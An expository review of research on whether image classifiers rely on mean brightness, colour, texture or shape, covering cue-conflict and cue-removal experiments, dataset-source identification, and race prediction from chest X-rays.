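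Borji and Lin gave a million noise images to a small convolutional network that was 99.2 per cent accurate on MNIST, then averaged the images it classified as each digit. Most of the averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. The researchers then used these averages as templates in place of the class mean images.

| Templates | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged noise from a convolutional network | 25.8% | 23.71% |
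| Averaged noise from logistic regression | 47.6% | – |
| Class mean images | 63.1% | 28.69% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% | – |

The averaged noise from logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, did not look like digits but classified them better than the recognisable averages did. A template that makes sense to a person therefore does not necessarily classify better. The convolutional network's templates are also a poor summary of a network that was 99.2 per cent accurate, because they capture only the part of its behaviour on noise that resembles a weighted sum.

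This method could in principle reveal a mean detector, because the average of the noise images it classifies as bright would be slightly brighter at every pixel than the average of those it classifies as dark. But noise images hardly differ in brightness. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 image has a random value from 0 to 255, nearly all the images have a mean between 120 and 135. A network that separates bright images from dark ones at a mean of 60 would classify them all as bright. Adding a different random constant to each noise image would make the method much more sensitive to brightness.

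### Does training without global statistics help?

In *Permuted AdaIN*, Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf (2020) tried to make networks depend less on global image statistics. They begin with an early face recognition system by Sakai and colleagues, which they say relied on average brightness. They cite the system but do not explain how anyone discovered this, so the claim needs better evidence before it can serve as a real version of the tank story.

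Their method, permuted adaptive instance normalisation, swaps statistics between images inside the network during training. For one channel of activations, image a receives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of image b:

a → σ_b·(a − μ_a)/σ_a + μ_b.

For example, if a channel has the values 2, 4 and 6 in image a, and the same channel in image b has a mean of 10 and twice the standard deviation, the new values are 6, 10 and 14. This is the one-dimensional formula for Gaussian optimal transport, but here the mean and standard deviation are computed over all the positions in one image.

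The correct label stays the same, so the swapped statistics become a less reliable guide to the class. Each layer swaps with a probability of 0.01. The paper's displayed formula reverses this probability, but its text and results make the intended meaning clear. In a network with 50 such layers, at least one swap happens in about 40 per cent of training steps. There are no swaps at test time.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | With swaps |
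|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100, InceptionV4 | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.1% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 79.1% |

Nuriel and colleagues argue that global statistics are different from texture, which consists of patterns in small patches. When they swapped statistics in a network trained to reproduce images, the overall colours changed but the fine details remained. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise 64 textures from the activations of their ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks. This classifier was most accurate at the swap probability that was also best for recognising objects. By contrast, a network trained to favour shapes became better at recognising objects but slightly worse at recognising textures, falling from 89.2 to 88.7 per cent. The distinction is reasonable, but a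 difference of half a percentage point is weak support for it.

The gains in accuracy do not prove that the original networks relied on global statistics, because occasional disturbances during training can improve a network just by preventing it from fitting the training images too closely. Not every disturbance helps, since ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 57.3 per cent when Nuriel and colleagues replaced the statistics with random numbers instead of those of another image. But this result shows only that the replacements must be realistic.

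Swapping helped in the last two blocks of ResNet-18 but not in the first, which is evidence against an explanation based on brightness. Accuracy was 76.1 per cent with swapping only in the first block, the same as with ordinary training, and 78.1 per cent with swapping only in the last two. Channel means in the early layers are closely related to an image's brightness and colour, but in late layers a channel's mean may measure how much of the image looks like fur or wheels. ResNet-18 averages its final channels to choose a class, so the late means are close to the evidence it ordinarily uses to decide what the image shows.

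Results on damaged images also fit the brightness explanation poorly. Nuriel and colleagues expected the largest gains for changes in weather and contrast, which alter global statistics, and smaller gains for noise, blur and pixelation. But with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the error score fell only from 57 to 55 for changed brightness, and from 77 to 66 for pixelation. Results from a different network, trained on CIFAR-100 with another augmentation method, matched the expectation better. Its error fell from 24 to 19 for changed brightness, but only from 34 to 33 for pixelation and from 37 to 36 for JPEG compression.

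A more direct test would be to swap channel statistics between test images in an ordinarily trained network and count how often its prediction changes to the class of the image that supplied the statistics. Swapping them one layer at a time would separate reliance on brightness and colour from reliance on the features that later layers detect.

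## Do networks classify by texture, shape or colour?

By the end of training, networks usually rely on something richer than class means. One candidate is texture, such as fur, scales or brickwork. Texture is still an average over the whole image, so it lies between mean intensity and shape. To compute such an average, take a measurement f of a small patch, apply it to the patches p₁ to p_K at all K positions, and average the results:

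T = (f(p₁) + f(p₂) + … + f(p_K)) / K.

If each patch is a single pixel and f is the pixel's value, T is the mean intensity. If f is 1 for a pixel of value 70 and 0 for any other, T is the height of one bar of the histogram. Patches of two neighbouring pixels are enough to distinguish stripes from a chequerboard, and patches 30 pixels wide can contain a piece of fur or an eye. T ignores where the patches are, so it can't describe an outline that runs across many of them. Nuriel and colleagues distinguish texture from global statistics such as overall colour, which single-pixel patches are enough to measure.

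*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere. By this definition, a photograph filled with bottles is a texture, but a single bottle is not.

### How far small patches can go

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can use only averages of local features. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s with most of the 3-by-3 filters replaced by 1-by-1 filters, so each final response depends on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores every class at each patch and averages the scores over the image.

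With 33-pixel patches, the network ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, it did so for 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet. The patches that influenced its classification most were not always part of the object. For example, it often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers on a greenish background, because anglers hold their catch up for the camera.

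Local patterns are therefore highly predictive on ImageNet, but this doesn't show that ordinary networks use them. Brendel and Bethge ran two tests of whether they do. In the first, they scrambled photographs with an algorithm that roughly preserves the local patterns but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise.

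The second test measured whether distant parts of an image affect the score independently, as they must in a BagNet, which only averages local scores. If a network instead relies on seeing both wheels of a bicycle together, covering one wheel might lower the score as much as covering both. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet for parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions between parts, so averaged local patterns describe them less well.

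### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images in which texture and shape conflict, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They made these cue-conflict images by combining photographs of objects on white backgrounds with photographs of textures. Their style-transfer algorithm adjusts an image until its activations in a trained network match the cat's layout and the elephant skin's averaged statistics. They made 1,280 cue-conflict images from 16 categories, using only source photographs that all four of their networks had classified correctly.

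The table shows how often people and networks chose the shape's category, counting only answers that matched one of the two cues.

| | Chose shape | Chose texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

People still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore shape and name the texture. Much deeper networks, and one trained on a different large collection of photographs, had a texture bias similar to ResNet-50's.

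Geirhos and colleagues tested whether this preference for texture came from the networks' design or their training data by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The outlines mostly survived, but the texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape in 81 per cent of conflicts between shape and texture, so the design does not force a network to classify mainly by texture.

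They also trained BagNets on the repainted images to check that little useful texture was left. The table gives the share of images for which the correct class was among the top five.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on repainted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
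| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Together these experiments are good evidence that networks classify by texture. Small patches of an image are nearly enough to classify ImageNet, and networks go by texture when it conflicts with shape. They stop doing so when they are trained on images whose texture doesn't predict the class.

### Removing frequencies from the image

An earlier experiment had suggested that networks depend on superficial features of their training images. *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (Jo and Bengio, 2017) filtered images in ways that left the objects recognisable to people. One filter removed the finest waves, and the other removed a random 10 per cent of waves, the same ones from every image. The table shows the error rates of a 200-layer network on CIFAR-10.

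| Training images | Tested on originals | Tested without fine waves | Tested without random waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Without fine waves | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Without random waves | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three kinds | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

A network trained on the original photographs made more than four times as many errors when they were blurred to remove the fine waves. But a network trained on the blurred images classified the originals almost as well as the first network did. The blurred images therefore contained nearly enough information to classify the photographs, and the first network had learned to rely on detail it could have done without. Using 92 layers instead of 200 made little difference.

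Jo and Bengio conclude that networks tend to learn surface regularities instead of abstract concepts. Their results fit that view but don't prove it, because a network can also fail on filtered images because they are unfamiliar. Training on all three kinds of image reduced the gap between the best and worst test results to 1.9 percentage points. Jo and Bengio doubt that this taught the network any concepts, and compare it to training on images altered to fool a network, which protects mainly against alterations of the same kind.

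The filter for fine waves keeps the wave of frequency zero, so it doesn't change the mean intensity of any colour channel. The random filter has a 10 per cent chance of deleting this wave from each channel independently, and therefore a 27 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³) of deleting it from at least one of the three. Deleting the wave removes all information about that channel's mean, but the experiment did not measure the effect of this loss separately.

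### Three objections to cue conflict

Burgert and colleagues reject the conclusion that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture, and make three objections to the cue-conflict images:

- The "texture" also carries colour and pieces of shape. In an image of a boat with the texture of chairs, parts of chairs are still recognisable.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object. If the object fills 30 per cent of the image, a network that averages over positions receives texture evidence from the whole image and evidence about the object's shape from less than a third of it.
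- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

The original experiments partly support the second objection. As a control, Geirhos and colleagues filled the outlines of objects with texture and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias weakened. They consider these images harder to interpret because a cut-out piece of texture still contains shapes of its own. Their test with different instructions doesn't answer the third objection, since the participants probably used the same icons.

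### Taking one cue away at a time

Burgert and colleagues removed cues from ordinary photographs instead of setting them against each other. They used two edits for each cue:

| Cue | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Cut the image into square pieces and shuffle them | Rotate each piece in place |
| Texture | Bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly keeps strong edges | Gaussian blur, which smooths everything |
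| Colour | Convert to greyscale | Exchange the red, green and blue channels |

They tested 20 people and 12 kinds of network on 800 photographs from 16 categories, and replaced the icons with an alphabetical grid of names. Shuffling a 3-by-3 grid of pieces was meant to remove global shape, and shuffling a 6-by-6 grid to remove local shape as well. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained.

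| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

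ResNet50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture but only 28 per cent without local shape. The same architecture kept 62 per cent without local shape when trained with a newer procedure that used more varied augmentation and a longer schedule. EfficientNet did badly despite its modern training, so the training procedure does not fully explain the results. CLIP's results were the closest to those of people.

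The scoring counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5, which made the networks look somewhat worse than they were. When Burgert and colleagues counted the most probable category instead, ResNet50's score rose from 28 to 36 per cent, but the order of the cues stayed the same.

Shuffling also adds straight lines where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, the researchers copied only these lines onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 54 per cent of its original level, while full shuffling reduced it to 7 per cent. The lines could therefore explain about half of the loss. For ConvNeXtV2, the figures were 91 and 35 per cent, so the lines had much less effect.

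### Is "local shape" different from texture?

A network that used only local patterns could also do badly on the shuffled images. In a 224-by-224 photograph, each piece of a 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. A patch 33 pixels wide fits entirely inside a piece at only 25 positions, so about 900 of the 36,864 possible patches, or 2 per cent, survive the shuffle. The rest cross a boundary between pieces, so after the shuffle they contain parts from different places in the photograph. For patches 17 pixels wide, about 37 per cent survive.

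BagNets with 33-pixel patches might therefore lose much of their accuracy in this test, although they ignore the position of every patch. Burgert and colleagues would call the lost information local shape, while Geirhos and colleagues would call much of it texture, since they allow a texture to contain small shapes, such as the bottles in a photograph of many bottles. So the two groups disagree partly about what "texture" means. Both could accept that ResNet-50 depends heavily on patterns a few dozen pixels wide and less on the outline of the whole object.

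### Satellite and medical images

Which cue matters also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50s on five collections each of natural photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. To compare collections with different numbers of classes, they rescaled the results so that guessing scored 0 and the original accuracy scored 1.

On natural photographs, the networks lost the most accuracy when shuffling destroyed local shape. On medical images, removing colour usually reduced accuracy severely, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. On aerial and satellite images, removing texture reduced accuracy the most, and removing colour also reduced it, probably because fields and residential areas have characteristic textures and colours but no fixed outline.

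Reliance on shape and texture also varies by class. For 88 per cent of ImageNet classes, losing local shape reduced performance more than losing texture did. The exceptions included corn, zebra and stone wall, which all have conspicuous repeating patterns.

### Preference is not reliance

Cue-conflict and cue-removal tests can give opposite results for the same network. Suppose a network adds 3 points to a class when it detects the class's texture and 2 points when it detects the shape. It labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant", by 3 points to 2, and classifies every other conflict image by texture too. If we remove the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still wins by 2 points to 0, and if we remove the shape instead, it wins by 3 to 0. Removing either cue therefore doesn't reduce the network's accuracy.

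The 77.9 per cent texture choices are therefore compatible with networks keeping 80 per cent of their accuracy without texture. Cues seldom disagree in ordinary photographs, so removing a cue comes closer to testing reliance in the sense meant here. Which cue a network prefers matters more when it has to classify images where the cues don't match as they usually do.

### New versions of both tests

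Two papers from 2026 revise the methods and reach different conclusions. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often could not recognise the textures in the cue-conflict images. Participants' answers scored 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. When networks trained on ImageNet could choose among all 1,000 classes, they recognised the shape in 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent.

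They also object to reporting only the ratio of shape choices to texture choices. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 per cent of shapes and 20 per cent of textures, although the second uses both cues far more.

The replacement benchmark contains 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes have distinctive shapes, such as clocks, and ten have distinctive textures, such as strawberries. The network receives images that isolate one cue, and its score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct class among all classes. For example, an image scores ½ if the network ranks the correct class second. Texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of both scores.

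ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this benchmark and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The benchmark avoids some faults of the cue-conflict test, but its result depends on which classes the researchers chose. With harder shapes or easier textures, the same network would appear to prefer texture. Unlike the cue-conflict images, the benchmark also doesn't make the cues compete, so it measures how well a network recognises each one alone.

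Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply directly to Burgert and colleagues. They argue that shuffling may cause a larger loss than smoothing just because it destroys more information about the class. To compare edits of equal strength, they describe each image by a fixed set of measurements that involve no neural network, and calculate

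J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories).

The damage done by an edit is 1 − J_edited/J_original. If J falls from 2 to 1.2, for example, the damage is 0.4.

Jiang and colleagues removed texture with Gaussian blur and removed shape by warping the image smoothly, which avoids the lines that shuffling creates. When the two edits did equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. They conclude that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the earlier result. They limit this conclusion to the edits, networks, photographs and measurements they used.

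This may not settle the question, because Gaussian blur weakens edges as well as texture. In the earlier validation by Burgert and colleagues, it kept only 66 per cent of their shape measure, compared with 80 per cent for the bilateral filter, so some of the loss could come from damaged shape.

The damage score may also exaggerate the effect of warping. It depends on where each pattern lies, so moving an ear by a few pixels can count as damage even if a network still recognises the ear. A warp would then harm the network less than a blur with the same score. Other measures of separation gave broadly similar results, but a score that ignored small movements would be a better check.

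The two kinds of test give more similar results for colour. In every network that Jiang and colleagues tested, converting images to greyscale reduced accuracy less than the other two edits did. Convolutional networks kept 91.5 per cent of their accuracy on average, and transformers kept 96.1 per cent.

### None of these edits removes mean brightness

Suppose a network answers "dog" whenever an image's mean intensity is above 120. It would keep nearly all its accuracy in all the removal tests, because the edits barely change the mean.

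| Edit | Mean over all three channels | Mean of each channel |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling or rotating pieces | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Gaussian blur or bilateral filter | Nearly unchanged | Nearly unchanged |
| Greyscale | Changes slightly | All three become equal |
| Exchanging channels | Unchanged | Moves to another channel |

For example, if the red, green and blue means are 150, 120 and 90, their average is 120. A common greyscale formula, which gives green the most weight and blue the least, produces a similar mean of about 126. The colour tests can therefore reveal reliance on differences between the channel means, such as a reddish tint, but not on overall brightness. A network that used only brightness would appear not to need shape, texture or colour.

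Burgert and colleagues also removed shape and texture together, which left little besides colour and brightness, and the networks lost almost all their accuracy. Colour and brightness are evidently not enough on their own for these networks to classify natural photographs, but they could still affect the classification when the shape is unclear.

The style transfer used to make cue-conflict images copies the brightness and colour of the texture photograph along with its patterns. A photograph of a cat on a white background might have a mean brightness of 190, and one of elephant skin a mean of 110. If the combined image has a mean near 110, a network that answers "elephant" because of the brightness would be scored as preferring texture. Restoring the cat photograph's channel means and testing the network again would show how many of its answers depended on the altered means.

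Training a network to rely less on texture does not make it robust to changes in brightness either. On brightened ImageNet photographs, the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained only on repainted images had an error score of 79.0, compared with 56.6 for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Some of this gap reflects the first network's lower accuracy on unaltered photographs, 60.2 per cent against 76.1. But it had a lower error score than the ordinary network when contrast was changed, 63.6 against 71.4, so lower accuracy alone is unlikely to explain why it did so much worse on brightness.

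## When does average brightness or colour give the label away in real datasets?

One way to find out whether brightness or colour predicts the label is to train a classifier on nothing else. Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) did this in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, which studies whether networks can learn useful features from artificial noise images. As one of their simple baselines, they reduced each image to its three mean colour values and trained a linear classifier on those.

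The table compares this baseline with always guessing the most common class, and with linear classifiers trained on raw pixels, on features from an untrained network, and on features from a network trained on ImageNet.

| Collection | Guessing | Mean colours | Raw pixels | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images, 10 classes) | about 10% | 40% | 18% | 69% | 90% |
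| Resisc45 (aerial images, 45 classes) | about 2% | 15% | 12% | 38% | 73% |
| Camelyon (tissue with or without tumour) | 50% | 70% | 52% | 74% | 80% |
| Retinopathy (photographs of the retina, 5 grades of disease) | about 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |

Mean colours help predict the label in the first three collections. On Camelyon, they beat guessing by 20 percentage points, compared with only 30 for the trained network. The corresponding gains are 30 and 80 points on EuroSAT, and 13 and 71 on Resisc45.

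About three-quarters of the photographs in the retinopathy collection show a healthy retina, so a classifier that always answers "healthy" would match the 74 per cent accuracy. That score is therefore no evidence that colour gives the label away. Even the trained network did no better. Averaging the accuracy over the five grades would reveal the problem, because always answering "healthy" would then score only 20 per cent. The baseline's 20 per cent on photographs of house numbers is uninformative for the same reason, since about a fifth of those digits are ones and always answering "one" would score about the same.

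Raw pixels did worse than mean colours, even though a linear classifier can compute the means from the pixels. On raw pixels, the classifier has thousands of weights to fit for each class, and Baradad and colleagues trained it on at most 20,000 images. A low score on raw pixels is therefore poor evidence that the mean is uninformative.

None of these figures shows that the trained networks used mean colour. Baradad and colleagues trained their networks to give similar features to copies of an image with randomly changed colour, contrast and saturation, some of them converted to greyscale. That should have made mean colour less useful to the networks.

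### Guessing which collection a photograph came from

Sometimes the label is the collection an image came from. Torralba and Efros introduced this task as "Name That Dataset" in their 2011 comparison of image collections. They trained a support vector machine on simple descriptions of images from 12 collections, and it identified the source clearly more often than chance, as Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) recount in *What Are We Really Measuring?*. The classifier could not have done so if the collections had all been fair samples of the visual world.

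Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with much larger collections. Their main test used YFCC (100 million photographs from Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the web) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from the web). They trained a ConvNeXt network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the right collection for 84.7 per cent of the test images, compared with 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. As a control, they trained a network to tell apart three separate samples from YFCC alone, and it did no better than chance on new images.

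In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) then tested which kinds of information reveal which collection an image came from. They made several versions of the images, each with different information removed, and trained a new network on each version.

| What the images keep | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Mean red, green and blue | 48.5% |
| Every pixel, in a different random order for each image | 52.2% |
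| Every pixel, in one random order for all images | 58.5% |
| Outlines from an edge detector | 71.0% |
| Broad waves, in greyscale | 70.4% |
| Fine waves, in greyscale | 79.2% |

Mean colour is again predictive, with an accuracy of 48.5 per cent. Liu and He asked 20 researchers to do the task using whole images, with unlimited time to browse labelled examples, and the researchers averaged slightly less, at 45.4 per cent.

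Most of the signal in the means comes from YFCC, whose photographs are much darker than the others. CC and DataComp have similar mean colours, and the network often confused them. A classifier that recognised every YFCC photograph and guessed at random between the other two datasets would score 66.7 per cent, so brightness only partly separates even YFCC from the others.

Shuffling the pixels of each image in a different random order preserves the colour histogram, and accuracy was 3.7 points higher than with the means. Using the same order for all images also preserves which values tend to occur at each position, and this raised accuracy by another 6.3 points. Several of Liu and He's participants noticed white backgrounds in DataComp. A cue like that would survive a fixed order, because the same shuffled positions would be white in many images.

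The network trained on fine waves lost less than three points of accuracy, even though the filter had removed the mean, which is the wave of frequency zero. When Liu and He randomly changed the colours of both the training and test images, accuracy fell from 84.7 to between 80 and 81 per cent. So brightness and colour are predictive here, but a network can do nearly as well without them. These results all come from retraining, so they don't show whether the networks trained on ordinary photographs relied on brightness or colour.

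### Traces of resizing

Saleknia and Sabokrou suspect a different low-level cue, the traces of each image's original size. The collections contain images of different sizes, and the software resizes them all to 224 by 224 pixels before training. Enlarging a small image makes it smooth, while shrinking a large one packs its detail more tightly.

Researchers gave artificial textures of different sizes to three networks trained to identify whether an image came from YFCC, CC or DataComp. DataComp has many images about 100 pixels wide, and the networks assigned 75 to 83 per cent of the 100-pixel textures to it. CC images are more common at 640 pixels, and the networks assigned 49 to 57 per cent of the 640-pixel textures to CC. The textures showed no objects, so these results are direct evidence that the networks respond to image size. Nobody has reported the equivalent test for brightness on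 this task, such as giving YFCC photographs the mean colours of DataComp ones.

Their other two experiments are harder to interpret. Shrinking every image to 112 pixels and enlarging it again reduced accuracy from about 85 to about 70 per cent, but this also destroys real detail. Networks trained only on the difference between each image and a resized copy reached 88 to 89 per cent, more than networks trained on the images themselves. Resizing hardly changes an image's mean, so brightness can't explain that score. But the difference image also contains the outlines of objects, so resizing may not fully explain the score either.

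The collections seem to differ in content more than Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude. They infer that the differences are small because, when they grouped the images by DINOv2 features without using the labels, the groups matched the collections only 47 per cent of the time. But the most obvious groups in a set of photographs need not match its sources, and a linear classifier trained on the same features was right 67 per cent of the time. Zeng and colleagues also replaced each image with a one-sentence description and still reached 63.8 per cent. This removes pixel brightness and any traces of resizing, although a description can still mention that a scene is dark.

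### Do large, varied collections remove such cues?

Branwen argued that no simple trick works across the many classes of a large, varied collection. A baseline from Baradad and colleagues gives this some support. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, classifying images by average colour was correct 5 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent for guessing and 60 per cent for features learned from ImageNet photographs. A network that used only average colour would do badly there, although average colour still gives some useful information about the label.

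Even varied collections can contain cues that reveal the label when the label depends on the source. YFCC, CC and DataComp are among the largest and most varied image collections, yet a network with only 7,000 parameters could identify which of the three an image came from 72.4 per cent of the time. Pretraining on ImageNet did not remove the cues either. Liu and He froze a network that had learned from ImageNet without labels and trained only a linear classifier on its features, which identified the collection with 76.2 per cent accuracy.

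This matters when someone trains a cat and dog classifier on photographs from more than one source. It does no harm if they use YFCC alone, because both animals then come from the same source. Suppose 90 per cent of the cats come from YFCC and 90 per cent of the dogs from DataComp, with equal numbers of each animal. A network that cannot recognise either animal but identifies the source 80 per cent of the time would label 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent, of the photographs correctly by answering "cat" for YFCC and "dog" for DataComp. Mixing the sources equally within each class would help, but adding more photographs in the same proportions would not.

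Medical researchers often have to combine images from several sources, because one hospital may treat most of the patients with a disease. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023), a review of bias in medical AI, describes COVID-19 models that had learned to recognise which institution an image came from instead of the disease. It also cites Zech and colleagues, who found the same in models that predicted pneumonia from chest X-rays. Differences in exposure and processing could identify a hospital, but so could many other things, so these cases do not show whether the models relied on brightness.

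### Recorded race in X-rays

The most thorough search for an intensity cue in medical images is in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists believed they could not read from an X-ray. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one. They worried that a network trained to diagnose disease might pick up race without anyone noticing and make more mistakes for some groups than for others.

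They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen person outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network gives 1. On X-rays, the networks had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Body-mass index, the patients' diagnoses and breast density each gave 0.61 or less.

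Several of their experiments bear on brightness:

- Average pixel thresholds for different tissues gave an AUC of 0.5, so they were useless for predicting race.
- Capping the brightest pixels at 60 per cent of full intensity, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.96 in one collection and 0.945 in another.
- Networks trained on images without their broad waves still did well, even when the filter had removed so much that no anatomy was visible.
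- Networks trained on images without fine waves did well until the images were severely blurred.
- Shrinking the images reduced the AUC, but it stayed above chance down to 4 by 4 pixels.

Capping pixel values does not rule out mean intensity as a cue. If one X-ray has half its pixels at 40 and half at 200, and another has half at 60 and half at 200, their means are 120 and 130. A cap of 153 lowers the means to 96.5 and 106.5, but the difference is still 10. The experiment rules out only the idea that the information lies entirely in the brightest pixels.

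Removing the low spatial frequencies is a better test because it also removes the mean. Networks can evidently predict race without the mean. Results on small images also suggest that the mean does not explain the predictions. Gichoya and colleagues tried sizes down to a single pixel, which would be close to the mean intensity, but the smallest size for which they claim a result better than chance is 4 by 4.

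In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) also blurred only the test images. Blurring keeps each image's mean almost exactly, yet the AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.72. The network trained on sharp images therefore needed more than average brightness, although part of the drop could have occurred because it had not been trained on blurred X-rays.

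In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced almost 300,000 chest X-rays to histograms, which give the percentage of pixels at each grey level, and trained several kinds of model to predict race from them. The best, a set of decision trees, had an AUC of 0.77. This does not contradict the 0.5 that Gichoya and colleagues found, because a histogram contains far more information than a few averages. For example, two X-rays with the same mean can differ in how many pixels are pure black, which may depend on how a technician framed the patient or how a machine processed the image. The result therefore doesn't show that the mean is predictive, and the networks that reached 0.91 or more must have used information beyond the histogram.

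### Exposure, view and processing

If grey levels carry information about race, the equipment is one possible reason, because hospitals differ in both their patients and their machines. Gichoya and colleagues found that the networks still performed well on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, so differences between sites can't be the whole explanation. But settings can also vary on one machine. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter found that the way technicians take an X-ray affects how well a network recognises race, and that correcting for this reduced the tendency to miss disease in underserved groups.

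The direction of the X-ray beam is an important setting. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, so the X-rays enter from the back. For a patient who must stay in bed, they usually enter from the front. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) examined 112,104 chest X-rays and found more recorded disease in those taken from the front. The odds of consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, were more than three times as high. Sicker patients are more likely to be in bed, so this link may have little to do with how the image looks. But it means that the view, and anything that reveals the view, can help predict disease. The analysis did not test whether a network uses this link.

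Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, came closest to testing intensity as a shortcut in diagnosis. They trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, then froze the networks and trained a new last layer to predict race. They repeated this with three kinds of preprocessing. One, CLAHE, divides an image into tiles and spreads out the grey levels in each, which makes dark and bright tiles more alike. It limits how far it stretches the grey levels, so it weakens differences in brightness but doesn't erase them. The other two kept only the lungs, one by cropping the image to a rectangle and the other by masking everything outside them.

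The table gives the AUC on new patients from MIMIC-CXR and on a second collection, CheXpert.

| Preprocessing | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Disease, MIMIC-CXR | Disease, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |

Evening out the brightness with CLAHE made almost no difference to either task. The networks could evidently diagnose disease without the differences it removed. This is evidence against a strong dependence on overall exposure, but it is not conclusive, because Sutariya and Petersen trained a new network on the processed images.

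Sutariya and Petersen also point out that a network's activations can contain information about race that its diagnoses don't depend on. Banerjee and colleagues had predicted race from a disease network's activations with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86 and called the result highly concerning. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Ben Glocker and colleagues found about as much information about race in a network trained only on ImageNet as in networks trained for diagnosis, which suggests that training for diagnosis added little. The lower figures in the table may reflect their more careful design, with frontal views only, one image per patient and varied training copies.

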